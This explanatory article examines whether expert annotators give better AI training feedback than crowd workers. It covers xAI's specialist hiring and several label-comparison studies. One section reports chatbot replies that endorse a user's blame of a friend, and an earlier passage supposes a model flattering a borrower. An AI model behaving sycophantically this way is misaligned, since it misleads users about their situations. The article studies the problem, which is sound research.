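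### What did the buyers pay for?

A $20 billion valuation is evidence that investors expect developers and other companies to keep buying expert feedback, but it doesn't prove that the feedback makes AI better aligned with what people want. Developers presumably expect the data to improve something they care about, and they can test that privately. But much of the data they buy is meant to make models better at paid work. Foody writes that the labs "want models that do economically valuable work". A rubric for loan memos may well make a model's memos more accurate, which is part of what a user wants, but it doesn't show whether the same model would flatter a nervous borrower or help a dishonest one hide a debt.

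Part of the growth also came from customers changing suppliers. SiliconANGLE suggests that Mercor may have gained from companies that left Scale after Meta's investment. Those companies were not necessarily replacing a crowd with experts, because Forbes describes the market in which Scale was a "powerhouse" as employing both clickworkers and people with doctorates. Surge's revenue lead over Scale in 2024 is better evidence that demand for expertise already existed, though revenue alone doesn't show whether Surge led because of expertise, good management or lower error rates among generalists.

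Most of the people who publicly explain the shift profit from it. Jonathan Siddharth, who runs the vendor Turing, predicted in The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics, biology and engineering* that the resulting models would surpass a combination of top people in physics, computer science and data science. Jai Das, who told Riley that Mercor had built "something hard to replicate", co-founded Sapphire Ventures, which invested in the November round. They may be right, but better evidence would come from a test that has generalists and experts label the same items and checks both sets of labels against a more reliable standard.

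### xAI's salaried annotators

Elon Musk's xAI was the main company to take a different path, hiring its tutors directly. On September 12, 2025, it sent dismissal emails to generalists who made up about a third of its annotation team. It promised to "immediately surge" its team of specialist tutors tenfold, with openings in science, engineering and mathematics, as well as medicine and finance, according to Entrepreneur. Engadget reported that the new specialists would provide labels and annotations and record their own audio and video.

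The following Monday the team's new head, Diego Pasini, told the remaining staff they could "breathe a sigh of relief". Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month* reports that the company then dismissed more people, even as it offered annotators a 10% raise.

Specialist hiring continued into 2026. In March, xAI was advertising for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). They were to teach Grok about subjects such as syndicated loans and the debts of failing companies, work much like the loan memo above. xAI also sought accountants and scientists, as well as comedians to improve Grok's humour, though gold items for jokes would be hard to write.

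xAI then paused hiring of specialists to train Grok, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported on June 3. The article contrasted xAI's approach with that of its rivals, which typically rely on contractors from outside firms. A machine-written summary, DoNews' *xAI暂停招聘AI导师，Grok专业训练策略调整* (2026), calls the pause temporary and attributes it to an overloaded personnel department, but gives no source for either claim. The pause was not complete, since within a week *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* (Liang, 2026) described a new advertisement for Chinese-language tutors.

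On June 8 an internal note announced that Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite-internet business, would replace Pasini. SpaceX had by then acquired xAI and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Daily Tribune's *xAI shakes up Grok leadership* (2026) reports that the change came as hiring slowed and people left the training team. The note put the number of experts in the hundreds, according to Bloomberg, which saw it (*Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team*, 2026). xAI had promised ten times as many specialists without giving a starting number, so hundreds could mean that the company kept its promise or fell well short.

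The case shows that a developer can replace generalists with specialists and still keep annotation in house, at least for a while. But it can't establish whether employing the specialists improved the labels, because the company also changed the size of the team, its leadership and its owner between September 2025 and June 2026. Any effect on Grok would be very hard to trace to one of these changes.

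xAI did not abandon salaried feedback work after the pause. On August 13, 2026, it advertised for a *Human Data Manager* (xAI, 2026) in Palo Alto at $100,000 to $186,000 a year plus equity. At about the same time, Musk told SpaceX's employees that Grok would learn from the company's own information, including data from its staff, and that they would be the AI's "parents", as Hong (2026), in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*, and Tech Brew report. Those employees are experts, and their employer knows them by name. But an engineer whose design files end up in a training set has not judged any of Grok's answers, and may never learn what the model took from them.

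## How far apart are expert and crowd labels on the same items?

Researchers have given the same items to experts and crowds since at least 2008, and the two groups' labels have ranged from almost interchangeable to almost unrelated. The labels tend to be close when any careful reader could do the task, and further apart when the task requires noticing a subtle error or applying an unfamiliar criterion. Expertise usually wasn't the only difference between the groups, since the experts often had more practice, gave more labels per item, or could see what the other experts had written. None of the studies compared employees with contractors, so their evidence is about expertise and working procedure rather than employment status.

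### From headlines to translations

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk to repeat five language tasks that experts had already done, and collected ten labels for every item. In one task, workers read 100 news headlines and rated how strongly each expressed six emotions, and how positive or negative it was overall. The 7,000 ratings cost $2 in total. A single worker's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.43 on average, while one expert's correlated with the other experts' at 0.58. Averaging four workers' ratings was enough to match one expert, except for fear, where even ten workers fell slightly short.

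In another task, workers decided whether "president" in a passage meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. The majority label differed from the expert label on one of 177 passages. That passage was about the Egyptian president visiting Libya, and the expert had wrongly labeled him as the head of a company.

Most fluent readers can do tasks like these. Judging a good translation is harder because the remaining mistakes are easy to miss. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warned that the studies supporting crowd evaluation had used older translation systems, and that their findings might not apply to better ones.

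Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, compared how crowd workers and professional translators scored the same translated passages from WMT 2020, a translation competition, on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). For Chinese to English, the professionals ranked the two human translations first and second out of ten. The crowd ranked them second and seventh, and gave first place to a machine system that the professionals ranked seventh. For English to German, both groups had the same two human translations as their top two, but the crowd's average scores for the ten entries spanned less than half a point, while the professionals' spanned nearly two.

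The professionals had an advantage besides training, since three of them scored each passage and only one crowd worker did. Their ranking has some independent support, because a separate group of six professionals produced almost the same order by marking individual errors instead of giving an overall score. Procedure also affected the rankings. In the competition's own English–German evaluation, a pool of researchers and translators used a different method and put one of the three human translations last, while Freitag and colleagues' professionals ranked it third.

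A test with planted errors doesn't rely on expert opinion as the standard. In a recruitment trial for *LongEval* (2023), annotators had to detect errors that researchers had planted in summaries. Mechanical Turk workers with "master" status, which Bai and colleagues had also required, scored 62% on this yes-or-no task. Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience scored 90%. The freelancers also agreed with one another far more than the Mechanical Turk workers did (Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 against 0.15). Both groups did freelance work online, so having a permanent job can't explain the gap.

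### One in eleven winners reversed

When people label their preferences between chatbot answers, the answers often contain no planted error to find. In 2024, Miranda and colleagues released MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. Two ordinary crowd workers and two screened domain experts judged every pair. The dataset's documentation calls the experts "expert crowdworker" annotators, so the two groups differed in subject knowledge and screening but were employed in much the same way.

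*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared expert and crowd verdicts on the same pairs of answers. Two people who disagree have no majority, so the main analysis kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other. The experts and the crowd gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. In most of those cases, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. They picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs (about 265).

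Including all 10,461 pairs requires a rule for when the two people in a pool disagree, and the results depend heavily on that rule. Here A and B are the two answers in a pair.

| How to settle a split within a pool | Verdicts differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pair out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
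| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |

Much of the range from 2.5% to 29.8% comes from differences in how the rates are calculated. If every split counts as a tie, two pools can name opposite winners only when both are unanimous. This happened for about 265 pairs, which is 9.2% of 2,885 but 2.5% of 10,461. The 29.8% comes from a rule that creates reversals. If both crowd workers choose B and the two experts split between A and B, the rule records the experts as choosing A, so the pools appear to disagree completely. This happens often because B was more popular overall, by 1.78 to 1.

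That leaves 9.2% as the most useful figure. Jha regards it as a minimum, since pairs that produce unanimous verdicts are probably the easier ones. But expertise may not explain all of the disagreement. If 80% of experts and 80% of crowd workers preferred A, two people picked at random from either group would both choose A 64% of the time and both choose B 4% of the time. When two experts agreed with each other and two crowd workers did too, the two teams would still pick opposite winners about 11% of the time by chance.

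To rule this out, one would compare two teams of experts, or two teams of crowd workers, on the same pairs. Jha doesn't report that comparison, but a second dataset gives a rough substitute. MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, includes answers judged by both its own research team and a group of recruited experts. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous within itself, the two groups named opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Neither group was a crowd, yet they picked opposite winners about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowd workers did.

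### Why the ranking of six models held

Jha ranked MultiPref's six models by win rate and got the same order from the expert labels as from the crowd labels. Switching pools changed each model's win rate by only −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, because many of the reversals on individual items cancelled out.

Two neighbouring models swap ranks only if switching pools shifts their win rates relative to each other by more than the gap between them. This relative shift had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The six models' win rates spanned about 20 points, so the average gap was 4 points and most neighbours were fairly unlikely to swap. One pair was only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping, but did not. When Jha resampled the data, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the samples.

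If ten models were spaced evenly across the same 20-point range, the gaps would shrink to 2.2 points, and each neighbouring pair would have about a 20% chance of swapping. The probability that at least one model changes rank would then be 0.86. With twenty models, the gaps would shrink to 1.1 points and the probability would rise to 0.9997. These estimates assume that the models' shifts are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, and Jha measured those shifts in only six models.

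A swap between neighbouring models in a ranking is a small change. Labels from either pool could probably separate the best five of twenty models from the worst five, but one pool's labels aren't reliable enough to show which of two close rivals is ahead.

Averaging also helps only if the reversals don't consistently favour one competitor. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese–English test, the crowd undervalued a human translation across 2,000 passages, so its ranking was misleading even with just ten entries.

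### Two panels that agreed only with themselves

The widest gap comes from *SummEval* (Fabbri and colleagues, 2020), in which 16 systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three people with a background in summarisation research and five Mechanical Turk workers scored each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The experts' average scores for the summaries had almost no correlation with the crowd workers' averages.

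In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found almost no correlation between the expert and crowd panels' scores, with values between 0.006 and 0.072 on the four criteria. The crowd workers had not clicked at random, because one worker's scores correlated with the average of the other four at 0.61 to 0.63. For coherence, the reliability of a panel's average score was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, where 1 would mean no random error.

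Narayanan then looked at how much each panel's scores depended on the system that wrote the summary and on the article it covered. The system explained 18–34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, no more than expected by chance. The article explained 11–16% of the crowd's variation, compared with about 6% expected by chance. If crowd workers gave high marks to every summary of a gripping article and low marks to every summary of a dull one, they would agree with one another, but their marks would be useless for finding the best system, because every system summarised every article.

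Which article was summarized explains only a small part of the crowd workers' agreement, however, and nobody has identified what explains the rest. A clerical error could produce the same pattern. If the released data attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the right article, the crowd workers would still agree with one another, and their scores would still vary with the article but not with the system that wrote the summary. There is no direct evidence of such a mix-up, but a correlation of nearly zero is odd for two groups of English readers judging, among other things, whether sentences are grammatical. Narayanan confirmed that the data reproduced the published agreement figures, but that check would not detect a mix-up.

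Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, measured the same gap with Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, −0.35 for consistency and −0.39 for fluency. The negative values arose partly because the two groups used different parts of the scale, which lowers alpha but not a correlation. The experts' median score for fluency was 5 on 86% of the summaries, while the crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion.

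Haldar and colleagues also found that the crowd workers tended to give a summary similar scores on all four criteria, while the experts distinguished between the criteria. The crowd may have been judging overall quality, but Narayanan found a correlation of only 0.07 between the two panels' overall scores.

The procedures also differed. The experts scored the summaries twice and could see one another's first-round scores the second time, while the crowd workers scored once and alone. Agreement among the experts rose from 0.41 in the first round, below the crowd's 0.49, to 0.71 in the second. The final expert scores may therefore partly reflect a standard that the three experts reached together. Narayanan warns against using the result to judge the crowd workers' skill, noting that they had passed a screening and earned about $12 an hour on average.

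### The crowd fell behind on the easy texts

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, taken from 14 published political science studies. The tasks included deciding whether a campaign message attacked an opponent and whether a parliamentary speech used emotive language. The three researchers, all PhD students, and 13 language models labelled 100 texts from each study. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one study. Everyone used the same written instructions, and the PhD students did not discuss difficult cases with each other.

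On the 20-text samples, the crowd workers' agreement with the PhD students averaged 0.20 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.33 for the language models. The models agreed with the students more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 studies. Half of the texts in each sample were ones on which the models had disagreed with each other, so both averages are lower than they would be on ordinary texts.

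PhD students in political science are trained readers, but not experts on all 14 subjects. As a check, the researchers asked five specialists to label the 20 texts from the study in their own field, which covered two of the 14 studies. This table shows how often the specialists gave the same label as each group:

| Specialists compared with | Texts on which the models mostly agreed | Texts that divided the models |
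|---|---|---|
| Other specialists | 93% | 60% |
| PhD students | 90% | 56% |
| Language models | 90% | 56% |
| Crowd workers | 68% | 66% |

The crowd did at least as well as the other groups on the difficult texts but fell behind on the easy ones. Its main problem therefore looks more like haste or unfamiliarity with the instructions than a lack of expertise, which should have put it furthest behind on the difficult texts. Crowd workers with more education or political knowledge also did not reliably do better once Nakamura and colleagues accounted for which study they had worked on. This evidence is tentative, however, because the specialists labelled only 40 texts in all.

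Better instructions made a large difference in the one study where the researchers rewrote them. They added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement among the three PhD students rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The students were no more expert in the subject than before, although writing the new rules must have helped them. Crowd workers who received the new instructions agreed with one another at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for those who received the old ones. Their agreement with the PhD students improved less, from 60% to 66% of labels, and this could be chance because the two groups had only 10 and 12 crowd workers.

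### What lay readers missed in a supportive reply

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a friend forgot their birthday because she never cared about them. One reply comforts the user and agrees that the friend sounds selfish. Another comforts the user and asks whether there might be a different explanation. Both are kind, but the first also agrees with the user's account of what happened and who is to blame.

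Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether lay people notice endorsement. They had GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts with no special instruction, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two annotators from a university counselling programme marked which supportive behaviours each reply contained. A group of 94 American adults recruited through Prolific did the same using a lay version of the checklist, with about three people judging each reply.

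The lay majority found 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained annotators had marked. When both trained annotators saw none, the lay majority also saw none 86% of the time. Lay people were much better at detecting comfort and reassurance. They found 86% of the instances, but also often saw comfort and reassurance where the trained annotators didn't.

The difference matters because lay people's overall ratings didn't reflect it either. The replies written as a friend contained more endorsement and fewer alternative explanations than those written as a therapist, but lay people rated the two about equally helpful, averaging 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. Those ratings may be good evidence of how helpful a reply feels, on which a counsellor has no special authority, but they are poor evidence of whether the reply encourages someone to think the worst of a friend.

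With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. The trained annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement, and the test included only cases that both had noticed. Each had also coded 60 replies, while a lay participant saw three, so practice may explain part of the gap. Endorsement isn't always a fault, since some users really have been treated badly. Chi and colleagues did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone.

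### What differed besides expertise

In most of these comparisons, something else about the work changed along with the annotators' expertise:

| Study or dataset | More expert group | Crowd or lay group | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues | 6 professional translators per language pair | 70 or 276 crowd workers | Professionals gave three scores per passage, the crowd one |
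| MultiPref | Two screened experts per pair of answers | Two ordinary crowd workers per pair | None evident, as both were crowd workers |
| *SummEval* | 3 people with a research background | 5 crowd workers per summary | Experts saw one another's scores and had a second round |
| Nakamura and colleagues | 3 PhD students | 165 crowd workers | PhD students designed the study and labelled far more texts |
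| Chi and colleagues | 2 people with clinical training | 94 adults | Trained annotators coded 60 replies each, lay people 3 |

None of these designs can show how salaries would affect crowd workers' labels. Employment might still matter indirectly, because a company can more easily ask its own staff to practise, discuss hard cases and learn revised instructions. *SummEval* and the political science experiment both suggest that these steps change labels a great deal. But a company can work just as closely with contractors, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

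These studies also don't isolate the effect of anonymity. The crowd workers were usually anonymous to the researchers, but they were also less expert or less practised, so any difference in their labels could have come from that instead.

### Which uses of the labels suffer

A ranking of a few well-separated models can stay the same when the annotators change because it averages thousands of labels. Differences between annotators don't average out when developers use labels one at a time. The clearest example is testing LLM judges, since developers often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people.

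Jha found that all three LLM judges tested on MultiPref agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Narayanan found the opposite on *SummEval*, where the largest judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.43 to 0.61 and with the crowd's at 0.03 to 0.07. In the emotional-support study, two LLM judges also matched the trained annotators' average endorsement scores better than they matched the lay average. LLM judges therefore don't generally lean towards crowds or experts, and a claim that a judge "agrees with humans" means little unless the developer reports which humans.

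Narayanan tested judges of six sizes from the same family of models. As the judge became 64 times larger, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd stayed close to zero. A developer with only the crowd's labels would have wrongly concluded that the largest judge was no better than the smallest.

Other factors can also distort such a test, sometimes more than the annotator pool does. Jha's judges reversed their preference on 24–45% of items when the two answers appeared in the opposite order. A developer who compared judges without controlling for order could easily mistake this effect for a difference between experts and crowds.

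Reward models also learn from individual labels, and Jha expects them to have the same problem but did not train any. The size of the effect should depend on why the pools disagree. If the reversals are random, they will mostly shrink the gap between the reward model's scores for good and bad answers without changing which scores higher. If one pool consistently overlooks or favours something, the reward model will learn to do the same. For instance, the lay helpfulness ratings from the emotional-support study would do little to train a reward model to score endorsement lower.

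Before paying for a full dataset, a developer could find out which kind of disagreement it faces by sending the same few hundred pairs of answers to two teams of experts and two teams of crowd workers, all with the same instructions. If experts disagree with crowd workers no more often than the two expert teams disagree with each other, the developer has little reason to pay extra for expertise on that task. If they disagree much more often, the developer can read the pairs they disagreed on and see what one group keeps missing.

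## How reliable are the experts?

Experts often disagree with each other, yet most comparisons between experts and crowds treat the expert label as correct. Jha found that the two MultiPref experts who judged each pair of answers gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, while people choosing at random between A, B and a tie would differ about 67% of the time. This disagreement contradicts the assumption in MultiPref's documentation that annotators within a group don't vary.

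Two experts can disagree because one made a mistake, because the question leaves something out, or because each has a defensible view. If every pair had one correct verdict, at least one of two disagreeing experts would be wrong, so the average MultiPref expert would be wrong on at least 25% of pairs, and on more if the two sometimes made the same mistake. A developer should correct mistakes, rewrite vague questions, and keep both verdicts when the difference is one of professional judgment.

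Experts' reliability can depend as much on the question as on who answers it. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students who had reviewed for conferences compared AI-written research proposals with proposals derived from published papers. They were unanimous on only 5–12% of pairs, when choosing at random between a win, a loss and a tie would have made them unanimous on about 11%. They may have disagreed because the proposals were about equally good, since the AI-written ones won 25 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 10. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), by contrast, two experts answered narrow yes-or-no questions about whether a model had identified a physical danger and chosen a suitable next action. They agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa between 0.97 and 1.00.

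### Physicians and missing information

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests medical answers against criteria that physicians agreed on. A criterion might be that the answer tells a user with chest pain to seek emergency care. A physician marks each criterion as met or not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks from 186 physicians, usually two per case.

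The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.36. OpenAI reported lower agreement between physicians, from 55% to 75%, probably because its measure gave more weight to the rarer "not met" marks. OpenAI's automated grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other.

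Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in the marks, while differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so a vendor would have gained almost nothing by dismissing them.

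Missing information mattered more. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen but doesn't mention being pregnant. One physician might accept a general answer, while another might fail it for not asking. A separate group process among physicians had already labelled many of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Kind of uncertainty in the prompt | Cases on which physicians split |
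|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medical knowledge is unsettled | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians did not disagree more often when the medicine was unsettled, perhaps because they can agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty. A developer could reduce disagreement by adding the missing facts to its test cases, but most of it would remain, because these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

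Some of the rest may come from individuals judging inconsistently. No HealthBench physician marked a case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For one borderline diagnosis, they repeated their earlier verdict only 53% of the time.

### What safety researchers argued about

Experts have even less to guide them when nobody knows the right answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and revised their scores.

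Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterward. Among preferences held with "strong" confidence, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it, but each of those two figures is based on fewer than 80 comparisons.

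To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly held preferences where the two scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Because these pairs are the clearest cases, the figures overstate how much researchers agree about proposals in general. The figures also measure only agreement between researchers, because nobody has carried out the proposals to see which led to better research.

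The recorded discussions help to separate the causes of disagreement. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons into seven groups, which fit the three causes fairly well:

| Cause | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | One researcher misread the proposal (17%) or didn't know of relevant earlier work (9%) | 26% |
| Unclear material | Both found the text confusing (6%), or it was unclear how far the proposal answered its prompt (5%) | 11% |
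| Professional judgment | They had different expectations about what would work (23%), or weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently (21%) | 44% |
| Other | | 19% |

About a quarter of the disagreements were therefore mistakes that a second reading or a literature search could fix. The differences in expectation, such as whether a training technique will work on larger models, may also have right answers, but the researchers had to judge before anyone knew them. Only the differences in weighting would remain once all the facts were known. If a developer uses the majority label in those cases, the model learns one group's priorities as though they were facts.

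### Experts who can't state their own rules

Experts may not score work by the rules they describe, so a written rubric may not capture their judgment. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine people from language-technology research and the IT industry who had scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores. One method used a few of the expert's scores and a description of their background to change selected weights in the model.

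Adding each expert's scoring criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts, made no difference for one, and helped for one. The experts may have relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words. They also wrote their criteria after scoring, so they may have invented tidy reasons for their scores. The model may also have been too weak to use the criteria, and the researchers tested only one model and one method of editing it. A more direct test would be to give the written criteria to a second expert and see whether that person's scores move closer to the first expert's.

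Lin and colleagues also asked experts to score some proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample could have been as small as eight scores. Still, a developer should occasionally ask annotators to judge the same item again. If they often contradict themselves, their disagreements with colleagues can't all be differences of principle.

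Lin and colleagues argue that many differences between experts are legitimate, because people can reasonably disagree about what makes a business idea promising. They suggest that a model should represent several expert views instead of imitating one. That makes sense for innovativeness, but less so for technical validity, where an expert who approves a machine that can't work has made a mistake.

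### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Experts make plain mistakes even when a question has one correct answer. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions for testing AI models. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI collected them from nearly 1,000 specialists. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

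Before submitting a question, specialists had to check that leading models could not answer it. This made the exam hard, but it also favoured questions with wrong official answers. Suppose specialists write 1,000 questions and give the wrong answer to 50 of them. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones remain too, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% to about 21%.

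Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the surviving questions, but they did not have to confirm that the answers were right. The reviewer instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) allowed three to five minutes per question, and reviewers did not need to solve anything that would take longer.

FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, later used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the chemistry and biology questions. It concluded that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading based on the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

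The exam's makers had already invited the public to report errors. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), they removed every error correctly reported before the programme closed in March 2025. After FutureHouse's criticism, they organised their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset. They found an "expert disagreement rate" of about 18% when several reviewers and the question's author could discuss each objection, and 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. They estimated a rate of 15.4% for the whole exam after students from leading US universities had fully worked through samples of questions. They also announced a version that they would keep correcting.

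The makers argue that some answers come from a contributor's own laboratory work and don't appear in the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option. Either could lead an outside reviewer to reject a good answer. But an answer that only its author can confirm is a poor basis for grading anyone else.

Some of the faults are also plain errors rather than disagreements. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a separate review, describes a question about a patient with paralysis of a nerve that controls eye movement. The official answer put the damage in the wrong part of the brainstem. In biology and medicine, 97% of the faults the review found in official answers were simply incorrect answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), by another team, closely examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible answers.

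These errors affect the score of any model or person graded against the exam. *HLE-Verified* reports that seven models scored 7–10 percentage points higher on the revised version, and 30–40 points higher on the questions that had been faulty. If 18% of the answer key in a recruitment test for human annotators were wrong, a candidate who answered everything correctly would score 82% and miss the 90% threshold that Safe RLHF used.

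### Trained writers and ordinary readers

Fiction has no correct answer to check a judgment against, and experts and users can want different things. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). Writers with graduate training in creative writing wrote short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, as did several AI models. Other trained writers and ordinary readers then compared the passages without knowing who had written them.

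When the models worked from instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, both for quality and for resemblance to the author. Ordinary readers did not share this preference. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, both groups favoured the AI's passages. The trained writers had therefore disliked features of the earlier passages, such as clichés, that ordinary readers minded less, rather than machine writing in general.

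Users' views should count most when the purpose is to please them and they can judge the result. Someone who asks for a bedtime story for a six-year-old is a better judge of its success than a novelist. Experts' views deserve more weight when users can't see the fault, as when lay people often missed that the chatbot's supportive replies endorsed one side of a quarrel. Experts may also notice problems that users would discover only later. A phrase that pleases someone reading one story may be tiresome by the twentieth, so a developer could ask users to judge a month of output before deciding that the experts are too fussy.

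### Why a degree is a weak test of judgment

A credential shows that someone once met a standard across a broad field, but an annotation task requires a much narrower skill, such as noticing that an answer omits a drug interaction. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which physicians' performance on one case didn't predict their performance on the next, and a study of 6,342 medical students in which individual questions accounted for about 80% of the variation in errors. A medical degree is good evidence that a person will do better than a random adult on medical questions overall, but much weaker evidence of which of two physicians will judge a given answer correctly.

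Borgohain and Mariathas found that matching physicians to their specialty made no detectable difference to how often they disagreed in HealthBench. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had marked, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Baig and colleagues still recommend matching researchers to narrower areas, because differing expectations about particular techniques caused many of the disagreements in TASTE.

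Qualified reviewers also don't always check the answers. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had graduate degrees in their fields, but they missed many wrong answers because their job didn't include solving every question.

A developer can test candidates for the skill it needs by planting known errors in realistic answers and seeing who finds them. The *LongEval* recruitment trial used this kind of test, but the freelancers who did better also had professional writing experience, so the trial doesn't prove that testing works better than checking credentials. For a fair comparison, a developer would hire one group by qualification and another by test score, then give both the same new items, for which it already has reliable answers.

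The test also has to be long enough. On a 20-item test, a candidate who is right 80% of the time will score from 13 to 19 (65–95%) about 95% of the time. A 200-item test narrows the range to roughly 149 to 171 (75–86%). The items should also cover the full range of work the annotator will do, because skill varies so much from case to case. A short test on one kind of case may be no better than a degree as evidence of skill.

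For tasks such as judging whether writing is good or research is promising, testing candidates against an answer key would screen out people who legitimately disagree with it. A developer could instead test whether candidates read carefully, know the relevant earlier work and give similar verdicts when they see the same item again.

### When experts need an AI critic

Some outputs are too long or too difficult for an expert to check alone in a reasonable time, such as a change to thousands of lines of code or a mathematical argument that draws on several fields. A model called an AI critic can read such an output and point out possible faults. If the critic flags a line of code, the expert has to decide whether that line contains an error, which is usually easier than searching the whole program for one.

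*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's tests of CriticGPT, a model that looks for errors in code. CriticGPT found more of the bugs that people had inserted into code than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so the experts contributed mainly by filtering its criticisms.

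Even with this kind of help, experts can disagree. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students reviewed 250 model answers that had been marked wrong on four sets of physics questions. They saw the question, the official solution, the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review. They decided whether the fault lay with the question or official solution, the grader, or the model, and could skip questions outside their expertise. On the 196 questions that two students reviewed, the two agreed 71% of the time. A third review settled the other 56.

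Every group worked with the AI review, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. The review may even have inflated agreement, because two students who trust the same mistaken criticism will make the same error. To reduce this risk, a developer could ask experts for an initial verdict before showing them the AI's comments, or give different experts comments from different models.

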